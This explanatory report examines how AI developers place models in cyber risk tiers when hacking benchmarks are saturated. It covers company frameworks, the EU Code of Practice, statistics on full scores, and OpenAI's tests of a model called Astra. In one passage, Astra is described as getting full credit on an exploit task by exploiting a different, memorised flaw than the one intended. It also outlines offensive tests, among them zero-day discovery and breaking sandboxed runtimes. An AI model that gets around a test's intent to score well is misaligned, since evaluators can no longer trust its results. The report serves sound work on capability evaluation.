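# Can a higher cyber risk tier be shown to be unreached when the hardest tests are saturated?

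## Cyber risk tiers and the duty to define one not yet reached

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Most of these frameworks include one or more cyber risk tiers. Each tier describes a hacking capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and the point at which a tier begins is its threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that most developers determine whether a model has crossed a threshold by comparing test results with it.

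Suppose a model gets full marks on its developer's hardest hacking test. The developer then knows that the model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do. The next tier may begin well above anything in the test. How can anyone then say that the model is below it?

Researchers call a test saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Many of the tests that developers use to measure hacking ability are now saturated. This is also a legal problem in the European Union, because developers who sign the EU's code of practice for advanced models must define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached.

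### What the tiers describe

The definitions use some terms from computer security. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no patch for it exists. An N-day is a flaw that has already been disclosed, so attackers do not have to find it themselves. They can still use it against any system whose owner has not installed the patch.

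OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for regulators, sets out the company's three cyber risk tiers. It serves as OpenAI's published framework under both Californian and EU law, and covers severe harm, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

| Tier | What the model can do | Some of OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods | Supplying published exploit information; advice that helps a campaign last longer |
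| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial help by removing bottlenecks to larger operations: it automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones; some technical novelty |
| 3 | With tools but no human help, develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or, from a high-level goal alone, devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Campaigns that the model directs itself; adapting to strong defences |

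Tier 3 uses the wording of Critical, the upper of the two cyber thresholds in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 is close to the lower threshold, High, but adds the phrase about small organisations. Because Tier 3 joins two capabilities with "or", a developer can show that a model has reached it by demonstrating either zero-day exploits or whole attacks, but must rule out both to show that the model has not.

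When a model reaches a tier, OpenAI chooses safeguards to suit the model and its planned release rather than applying a fixed list. It then judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has only one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition has no criteria for zero-days, hardened targets or autonomy, so whether a model has reached the level depends on Google's estimate of harm. Google also sets alert thresholds below the level, meant to warn that a model may reach it before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold,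 staff assess how close it is to the level and draw up a response. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, they may respond by moving the alert threshold.

Once a model is at the level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before most releases outside the company. It also recommends security strong enough to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. But Google may accept less if comparable models from other companies are already public with weaker protection, so the same tier can lead to different safeguards in different years.

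Meta announced the second version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from three cyber outcomes, each involving large-scale casualties or significant financial loss: a cheaper or easier cyberattack, the automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, and fraud at scale. Meta's staff try to simulate a scenario for each outcome. The zero-day scenario concerns flaws that teams of human experts would need an average of a month or more to find, which is the closest any of these companies comes to a numerical cyber definition.

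A model is at Meta's "high" threshold if its release could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, and Meta then releases it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate". A model is at the "critical" threshold either if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a scenario, or if its release could make possible a scenario that nothing else makes possible and Meta has no way to mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. At that threshold, Meta restricts development as well as release. A hacking test alone therefore could not show whether a model has moved from high to critical, because that depends partly on whether Meta can mitigate the risk.

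These definitions also change. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all of these companies, listed their thresholds as of January 2026 side by side in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). At that time, Meta's first cyber outcome was the automated compromise of a corporate network with best-practice protection, such as full patching. The April version refers instead to security that is typical for that kind of network. A typical network is easier to break into, but the new version also requires large-scale casualties or losses, so it is hard to say whether the threshold is higher or lower overall.

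Anthropic's entry has changed more. The Forum's table gives the company a cyber threshold, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic may still have a cyber tier elsewhere, since it deals with laws such as California's in separate compliance documents. In the policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and leaves open how they do so.

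The Frontier Model Forum finds two ideas recurring across the industry, a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. Companies combine these ideas differently. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security, who uses the model to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Microsoft's top level covers both a low-skilled attacker who gains meaningful help with major vulnerabilities and an expert team that develops new strategies against hardened targets. The same model, with the same test scores, could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

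### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The Act leaves the method fairly open, and the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) fills in the detail. The European Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the incentive to sign is a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as a demonstration of compliance with the Act. However, the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported the Code and that Meta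 would not sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act. The Commission planned to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The duty to define an unreached tier is in Measure 4.1. The wording here follows Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web copy of the final text by a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups; the Commission's PDF is the authoritative version. Signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk, and the tiers must meet three conditions:

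- They are "defined in terms of model capabilities", to which a developer may add the model's propensities (what it tends to do), estimates of risk, or other suitable metrics.
- They are "measurable".
- They include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached".

A developer may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, unless it is one of the four risks that the Code specifies. CSET lists cyber offence as one of the four, so developers must use tiers for it.

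The third condition is relative to the model, so a developer that satisfies it today can fall short with its next release without changing its framework. OpenAI's Tier 3 is the last on its list and Google has a single cyber level, so a model that reached either would leave its developer without an unreached cyber tier until it defined another. The condition is probably meant to keep some threshold above the model at which the developer would have to reconsider. This may conflict with the second condition, which requires tiers to be measurable. Measure 4.1 doesn't explain what makes a tier measurable. On a strict reading, a tier is hardly measurable if every test for it stops below its threshold, though a looser reading would accept expert judgement as measurement.

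Signatories must then apply their criteria with a safety margin, so that they act before anyone has shown that the model has crossed the threshold. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, but it must suit the risk and account for three sources of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong, and the safeguards may fail. For errors in the assessment, the Code's examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Under-elicitation means that the testers did not get the model's best performance, so its score understates its ability. A developer can allow for this if it knows roughly how far the score is from the threshold. Full marks on a saturated test set a minimum for the model's ability but no maximum, so the developer can't estimate that distance or apply a margin to it.

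Under the neighbouring measures, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and it must add mitigations and repeat the assessment. It must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer that places its model below a tier must therefore explain that placement to the AI Office.

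According to CSET, the tiers are valuable mainly because developers set them in advance. A company chooses how much risk it will tolerate, but it cannot quietly change that choice just before a release. This seems right, but the protection lasts only until the company revises its framework, and the 2026 revisions at Meta and Anthropic suggest that developers do so often.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may be tiered, but the law does not require developers to define a tier that the model has not reached.

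### The kinds of test

A hacking test measures a model together with its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, budget and training that testers use to bring out the best it can do. An attacker with more patience or better tools may get further, so OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Developers generally look first at a version without safeguards, because the tiers concern what the model could do without restrictions.

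The oldest format is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which security professionals use for training and competitions. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is automatic. The Frontier Model Forum faults these tests because developers equip their models so differently that scores are hard to compare, the task specifies exactly what to look for, and published solutions may have been in the model's training data.

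Other tests give the model real software with a disclosed flaw (an N-day) and require it to trigger the flaw or write an exploit. CVE-Bench, which OpenAI cites, and CyberGym, which Anthropic cites, are public collections of such tasks from 2025. These tasks are closer to real work than puzzles are, but somebody has already found each flaw, and reports about it may be online. Both collections also have a maximum score, so models can saturate them.

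In a zero-day search, the model looks for unknown flaws in current software. This test most closely matches the first half of OpenAI's Tier 3, and nearly every company in the Forum treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. Testers can confirm a working exploit by running it, but they have no list of the flaws there are to find. If the model finds none, they cannot easily tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none within reach.

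A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model attempts a multi-step attack. The model has to map the network, gain a foothold, acquire greater privileges and move from machine to machine towards a goal. Ranges provide evidence about the second half of Tier 3, which is carrying out a whole attack from a high-level instruction. The Forum notes that their usual weakness is that nobody is defending the network.

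Expert-led assessment covers both red-teaming and controlled trials. In red-teaming, security specialists probe the model by hand and follow up whatever looks promising, which lets them find abilities that no fixed test anticipated. In a controlled trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. Only the trial directly measures how much the model helps people, which is what Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds are about.

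The Forum advises combining these sources, because a single evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

### Five ways to place a model

When a model saturates the hardest tests, developers and evaluators have several options. They can look for direct proof that the model has reached the tier, such as a working exploit against a real, well-defended system. They can also argue that the tier is unreached, based on harder tasks that the model fails or steps in an attack that it cannot complete. OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious and treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. Evaluators can also estimate a model's tier from the pace of earlier progress and from real incidents, two kinds of evidence that signatories of the EU Code may already use. Finally, developers can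 judge the overall risk from a model and its safeguards and rely less on the model's tier, an approach that Anthropic's current policy leans towards.

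## What a saturated test can still show

Developers need approaches like these because their older hacking tests saturated quickly, most of them between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. A full score on such a test still provides some evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### How the tests filled up

Cybench has the longest public record. It consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions, and the hardest took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, according to AI World, an online publication. Irregular, a security lab that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models still scored under 25% in late 2024, and Irregular dates the sharp rise to the second half of 2025.

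Anthropic's models saturated the test a few months later. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the 40 challenges. The model solved an average of 93% on a single attempt, up from 79% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and solved all of them when given 30 attempts at each. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April, attempted 35 of the challenges ten times each and succeeded every time.

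In its *System Card* (2026), the test report released with Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that it "can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" because its cyber tests were saturated. Anthropic went too far in applying this to all its cyber tests. Opus 4.6 had failed four of the 49 challenges in the company's wider set and scored only 66% on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks from real software. Mythos Preview then scored 83% on CyberGym, so that test could still separate the two models. But Anthropic had another reason to distrust its tests, since its staff had seen abilities in Opus 4.6 that none of the tests captured.

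The rise was steeper at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The challenges were public and professional-level, and each required chaining at least two exploitation steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that staff ran each challenge 16 times and counted whether the model could solve it within 12 attempts, so a model could score well without being reliable.

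GPT-5.5 saturated this set in April 2026, so OpenAI did not run it on GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power. The company then built a harder set from 63 challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved even with a large computing budget. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its next flagship, scored 96.7% on them. The capture-the-flag test that the company retired in the system card for GPT-6 Astra was this harder set, the second it had used up in less than a year.

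OpenAI retired CVE-Bench at the same time and for the same reason. It could run 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, which are built on flaws in web applications. The model had to probe each application from outside, without the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI counted only single attempts because it wanted to measure consistency, and its security staff considered the flaws fairly straightforward. GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models each scored only slightly above their predecessors. On a test close to its maximum, scores would rise only slightly even if the models had improved a great deal.

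ExploitBench was supposed to be much harder. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into an exploit. Graders check for 16 capabilities, from merely reaching the faulty code up to running any code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if it does this in any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI. Astra, which the company has placed in its Critical tier, scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

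New tests can now be nearly saturated when they are first used. Astra's system card was the first in which OpenAI used SRE-Bench, a set of 262 compiled programs that a model must reverse-engineer without the source code. Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, a July 2026 Axios article, quotes Stanford's AI Index as reporting that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. A founder of Armadin, a company that sells AI red-teaming, told Axios that its agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise. Armadin has an interest in that claim, but the developers' own figures also show rapid saturation.

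### Why full marks carry so little information

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams, makes it possible to calculate how much a result reveals. Its standard formula for the chance that a model solves a task is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

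The information that one task provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). It is greatest when P is 0.5, because the outcome is then hardest to predict, and it falls towards zero as success becomes certain. With a = 1, a well-matched task provides information of 0.25. A task 5 units too easy, which the model solves 99.3% of the time, provides 0.0066, about 1/38 as much.

The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. It is about 0.31 for 41 well-matched tasks (the size of ExploitBench) and about 1.9 for 41 tasks that are 5 units too easy. Adding easy tasks is a poor remedy, since it would take around 1,540 of them to match the precision of the 41 well-matched ones.

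| Model's ability above the tasks' difficulty | Chance of solving one task | Chance of full marks on 41 tasks | Standard error of estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | practically zero | 0.31 |
| 3 units | 95% | 14% | 0.73 |
| 5 units | 99.3% | 76% | 1.9 |
| 7 units | 99.9% | 96% | 5.2 |
| 10 units | 99.995% | 99.8% | 23 |

The third column matters most for risk tiers. Full marks make it unlikely that the model is less than about 3 units above the tasks. But models 7 and 10 units above the tasks would both almost certainly get full marks, so the test can't distinguish them, and a tier's threshold could easily lie between them. The formula gives no best estimate of ability for a model that makes no mistakes, because a higher assumed ability always fits the data better.

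The tasks in real tests vary in difficulty, so a strong model's score depends mostly on the hardest few, and hacking ability probably can't be measured on a single scale. But the basic pattern still appears. Anthropic uses item response theory to combine hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, into one index of general capability, fitted on about 300 models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars.

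Irregular's tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show the same thing within cyber. Its Atomic Challenges each test one skill, and both models were strong on many of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found only small differences between the models on these challenges. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. Someone who saw only the easier test would have concluded that the two models were about equally dangerous. Similar confusion arose earlier in 2026 when people compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI, a research group, attributes part of it to nearly saturated benchmarks.

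Near the maximum score, chance can even put models in the wrong order. On a biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions, the best of the GPT-5.6 models scored 84.1%, lower than GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI suspected saturation and noise, which is plausible because chance alone would typically move such a score by about 5 percentage points.

Developers don't really need a precise estimate of ability, though. They need to know whether the model is in the tier, and for that question Bayes' rule is more direct. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has reached the tier. Suppose also that 99% of models in the tier would get full marks on the test, and so would 90% of models below it. The model gets full marks. The chance that it has reached the tier is now:

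(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.297 / 0.927 = 32%

The test has raised the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is in the tier by two percentage points. If only 20% of models below the tier would get full marks, the same result would raise the estimate to 68%. The model's score is the same in both cases, but in the second, fewer models below the tier would achieve it.

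A less than perfect score would have been much more informative. Under the first set of assumptions, it would have cut the chance that the model has reached the tier from 30% to 4%, because models in the tier almost always score perfectly. But the developer should expect a less than perfect score only about 7% of the time. Saturation therefore weakens the case that a tier is unreached, because the test will now almost never supply the good evidence it once could have.

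A long list of full scores isn't much stronger evidence than one. If ten tests were fully independent, and each provided evidence as weak as in the first example, together they would raise the developer's estimate from 30% to 53%. The true figure would be lower because the tests would not be independent, since a model that saturates one capture-the-flag set will usually saturate the next.

Nobody knows the real percentages, because so few models have a settled tier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's second capture-the-flag set, and OpenAI placed it below Critical, so near-full marks on that set are weak evidence that a model is Critical. On ExploitBench, Sol fell more than 20 points short of the maximum, so Astra's perfect score there is some evidence that Astra is Critical. However, one comparison between two models from the same company is a weak basis for a percentage, and there are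 reasons to think Astra's score was inflated.

### What 41 successes out of 41 establish

If the score isn't inflated, solving all 41 tasks shows with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on tasks of that kind is above about 93%. A model with a true success rate of 93% would solve 41 independent tasks in a row only about 5% of the time (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). If a developer's threshold were exactly this ability, the result would be enough to show that the model had reached it.

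The claim depends on how the test defines success. On ExploitBench, a model succeeds if at least one of its five attempts does. If the flaws were equally difficult and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded in only 60% of its attempts would still have about a 66% chance of a perfect score. The 93% is therefore a rate for sets of five attempts. The difference may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying, but it would matter a lot to one who gets a single try before the defenders notice. Opus 4.6's original Cybench results show this gap, with 93% on a single attempt and 100% within 30.

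It also depends on the tasks being independent, and the developers' tests are weaker in this respect than their task counts suggest. All 41 ExploitBench flaws are in one piece of software. The 262 tasks in SRE-Bench come from only 19 original programs, which the test's designers compiled in different ways. If a model tends to solve either all versions of a program or none, the test provides evidence closer to that of 19 tasks, and solving all 19 would show only that the success rate is at least about 85%.

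An experiment by Anthropic shows that a high success rate can come from exploiting the same few bugs repeatedly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes from the Firefox browser, sorted into 50 categories, and asked it to turn them into working exploits, with five trials per category and without some of the browser's normal defences. The model achieved full code execution in 72.4% of the 250 trials, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card's cyber chapter. Almost all of these successes relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and repeated the exercise, full code execution fell to 4.4%, although the model still gained partial control in most trials.

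The larger limitation is that ExploitBench tests only part of an attack. It gives the model a known flaw and the patch that fixed it, and leaves out much of what protects V8 in a real browser. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the model can find an unknown flaw, get past the browser's other defences or carry an attack through a whole network. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on abilities like these, and no number of further successes on ExploitBench would demonstrate them.

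OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 about its lower threshold, High. It was then using three cyber tests (capture-the-flag, CVE-Bench and a cyber range), and it called excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to count as High. Failure on any of them could therefore rule High out, but success on all three could not show that a model had reached it. Once models pass tests of this type, the developer can no longer use them to determine whether the models have reached the tier.

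A test that is saturated for one model may still work on weaker ones. OpenAI relied on this for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are smaller models in the same family as Sol. It had used other evidence to judge that Sol was below Critical. Terra and Luna scored lower than Sol on tests such as the capture-the-flag set, so OpenAI extended the judgement to them without repeating the expensive work. This seems reasonable for such closely related models, provided the smaller ones have no special strength that the tests miss.

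Testers can also make a saturated test harder by giving the model a single attempt, a smaller budget or less time to reason. This can show that one model is cheaper to run or more reliable than another, which matters to anyone attacking on a large scale. On SRE-Bench, for example, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens (units of text a model produces) as Sol. But Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort, so lowering the effort no longer reveals its limits on that test.

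### False ceilings and inflated scores

All of this assumes the score is right. At a true ceiling, the model has solved every task in the test. Sometimes a defect in the test keeps models below 100%, and this false ceiling is easy to mistake for a limit of the models.

Faulty grading is one cause, and it affected Cybench. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that its graders had marked some correct submissions as wrong. In the corrected results in *Section 3*, the share of challenges solved on a single attempt rises from 79% to 89% for Opus 4.5 and from 93% to 100% for Opus 4.6. Part of the change may come from dropping two of the 37 challenges, but if the corrected figures are right, Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling in February, and its apparent 7% failure rate was mostly a grading error.

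OpenAI had the same problem with SEC-bench Pro, in which models look for 183 known flaws in two JavaScript engines. The public grader could not always distinguish crashes caused by the flaw in question from other crashes, and OpenAI concluded that this had created an "error ceiling". It added a second AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant code stops the attack. This probably improves the grading, but a model's score now depends partly on another model's judgement.

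A test may also contain tasks that nobody could solve. The clearest example, from outside cyber, is a set of 20 problems that OpenAI used to measure research ability, each of which had held up its own teams for more than a day. OpenAI stopped using the set after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. The best score in the GPT-5.5 system card was 5.8%, so some of the apparent room for improvement was not real.

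When placing a model in a tier, a false ceiling is more dangerous than a true one. A developer that sees 100% knows that its test can't measure anything higher, but one that sees 93% may cite the remaining 7% as proof that the model has limits and argue that the next tier is unreached. Before making that argument, the developer should read the transcripts of the failed attempts and confirm that someone can solve the tasks. Several strong models stopping at the same score, or failing on the same few tasks, is a warning sign.

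Scores can also be too high, usually because of contamination, which means that the model's training data included the tasks or their published solutions. Some older models' scores in the Cybench record that Irregular uses have already been lowered for this reason.

OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated in this way. In one task, for example, Astra received the description and patch for a known flaw but failed to build a working exploit from them. It then recalled a different publicly known flaw in the same version of the software, used that one to run its own code, and got full credit. If Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw in all five of its attempts, it solved at most 40 of the 41 tasks as intended, and the floor under its success rate drops from about 93% to 89%. If there were many such cases, the floor would be much lower.

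How much this matters depends on which ability the tier describes. A model that remembers many published flaws and recognises when one applies would be useful to anyone attacking unpatched systems. A developer assessing that danger might fairly count Astra's substitution as a success. But it is weak evidence of the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, which is what the Critical threshold covers. ExploitGym, a larger public test of the same type, addresses this by having an AI judge confirm that each exploit used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4% on it, so it is still far from saturated. OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

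Private tests are another check on contamination, and they suggest that most of the progress since 2024 is real. On the hard tasks in Irregular's private set, the strongest models scored close to zero until the middle of 2025 and roughly 60% by the end of that autumn. Memorization can hardly explain this rise, because the tasks were never public. Irregular credits better reasoning, better training data and better tools around the models. Private tests can still saturate, however. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated the company's private single-skill tasks, including those it had rated as hard.

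The evidence for individual models is less clear. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised OpenAI's capture-the-flag score from 27% to 76%, but in Irregular's tests on private challenges it did no better than GPT-5, and possibly a little worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium and 1 hard. One explanation is that contamination inflated the public score. OpenAI's explanation is that Irregular did not have time to make full use of the model's ability to keep working after its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) is full, which helps on long hacking tasks. If so, the private score was too low and the public score was closer to the truth. The published results fit either explanation.

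## Showing that a tier has been reached

One response to saturation is to treat it as a fault of particular tests and build harder ones. A fixed list of tasks has a maximum score, but testers can keep drawing new tasks from real software. Browsers and operating systems still contain undiscovered flaws, and researchers keep disclosing new ones. A capability tier describes what a model can do, so testers can confirm that a model has reached it by watching the model do it.

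Such a demonstration can be much stronger evidence than full marks on an easy test, but a failed attempt does little to rule the tier out. Suppose again that a developer starts with a 30% chance that its model is in the tier, and now asks the model to do what the tier describes. Half of the models in the tier would succeed, as would 1% of models below it, through luck or a mistake in the test. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the developer's estimate from 30% to 96%. A failure lowers it only to 18%, because half of the models in the tier would fail too.

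OpenAI used this approach to assess Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold, making Astra the first model it had placed in that tier.

A model is Critical if it can autonomously develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra met, but its plain-language summary follows the first. OpenAI wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

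### The automated tests

Besides the original ExploitBench, OpenAI ran five automated tests. The scores below come from the system card and from OpenAI's launch announcement.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Bearing on Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed ExploitBench | Exploit 20 recently disclosed V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) | First condition, but with known flaws |
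| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in varied software | 42.4% | 30.3% | First condition, but with known flaws |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% | First condition, but finding only |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse-engineer 262 compiled programs | 88.0% in one attempt, 99.2% in four | 55.9% in one, 68.7% in four | A supporting skill |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 targets, nearly all through zero-days | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | First condition, but with softer targets |

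OpenAI refreshed ExploitBench in response to suspected contamination of the original. The new version has 20 high-severity flaws from 13 stable releases of Chrome. The model has to use the specified flaw to run its own code in V8 or in an official Linux release of the browser.

Astra's score fell from 100% on the original test to 39.0% on the new one, but contamination may not explain the whole drop. The original test counts the best of five attempts and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. The new score is probably an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8. The new targets are also closer to a complete browser. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution at all, in which case a score of 100% would be impossible.

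The comparison with Sol is more useful. Sol's score of 5.5% is too low because it kept hitting the test's limit of 300 turns. Under looser limits Sol scored 11.5%, but Astra's success rate was still more than three times as high on flaws too recent for Astra to have memorised. Although the test was designed around known flaws, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits, which is direct evidence that it can find and exploit unknown flaws.

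The original ExploitBench gives some idea of how long a harder test stays useful. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reported baseline results in May for 41 flaws. The first researcher to submit a working exploit for any one of them would qualify for a $10,000 bounty from Google. In the standard setup, with three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 flaws and the eight publicly available models on none. GPT-5.5 managed one when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. By September, Astra had a perfect score. So the view that harder tests are possible was right in May, but this one was useful at the frontier for only about four months.

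ExploitGym is further from saturation. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes an original set of 898 flaws, and OpenAI used a later version with 869: 502 in ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and gets credit only for running code on a remote target. Astra led Sol by 12 percentage points, but both models still failed most of the tasks.

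SEC-bench Pro tests the other half of the work, finding the flaw. With the repaired grader, Astra beat Sol by only 6 points. Sol scored near 80%, and OpenAI had already placed it below Critical, so Astra's slightly higher score does little to show that it belongs in the Critical tier.

Of the attempts to avoid contamination, SRE-Bench took the most work. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) reports that reverse-engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours on it. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and 44 mechanisms to protect them against analysis. The team's experiments confirmed that both secrecy and size matter. Sol and GPT-5.5 fully solved both a small private program and a large program of mostly public code in every configuration. The two models' results differed only on a program that was both large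 and new.

Even so, Astra solved 191 of the 262 versions on every attempt and another 69 on some attempts. For those 69, an attacker would have to identify a correct attempt without the test's private grader. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 98.1% within four attempts, so the paper that introduced the test already contained near-perfect scores from two companies.

None of this bears directly on either condition, because the designers deliberately left out exploitation. But it does remove one possible limit, since a model that couldn't read compiled programs would have trouble reaching "many" critical systems. Attackers can get much important software only in compiled form. Spence and colleagues cite an official US catalogue in which 46.5% of the flaws that attackers have exploited come from vendors that do not release source code.

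Of the five tests, Sandbox Bench comes closest to meeting the first condition. OpenAI built its 22 puzzles around real software similar to what it uses internally, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra broke four of five runtimes (programs that execute other programs' code), five of fourteen file parsers and one of three proxies that control outgoing traffic. Sol broke one runtime. However, OpenAI runs these components inside containers and hardened virtual machines rather than relying on them for security, so Sandbox Bench shows that Astra can exploit unknown flaws in real code but not that it can beat strong defences.

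### The browser and the kernel

The evidence closest to the threshold's wording comes from two live targets, a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer). Security researchers working with an AI agent usually point it at a promising part of the program, suggest ideas and steer it away from dead ends. OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do by itself. Its experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give Astra any expert knowledge or influence the direction of its research.

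Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard agent software, with web access and up to 64 subagents that could take on parts of the job. It received a goal, the target's source code, compiled builds and common tools such as debuggers.

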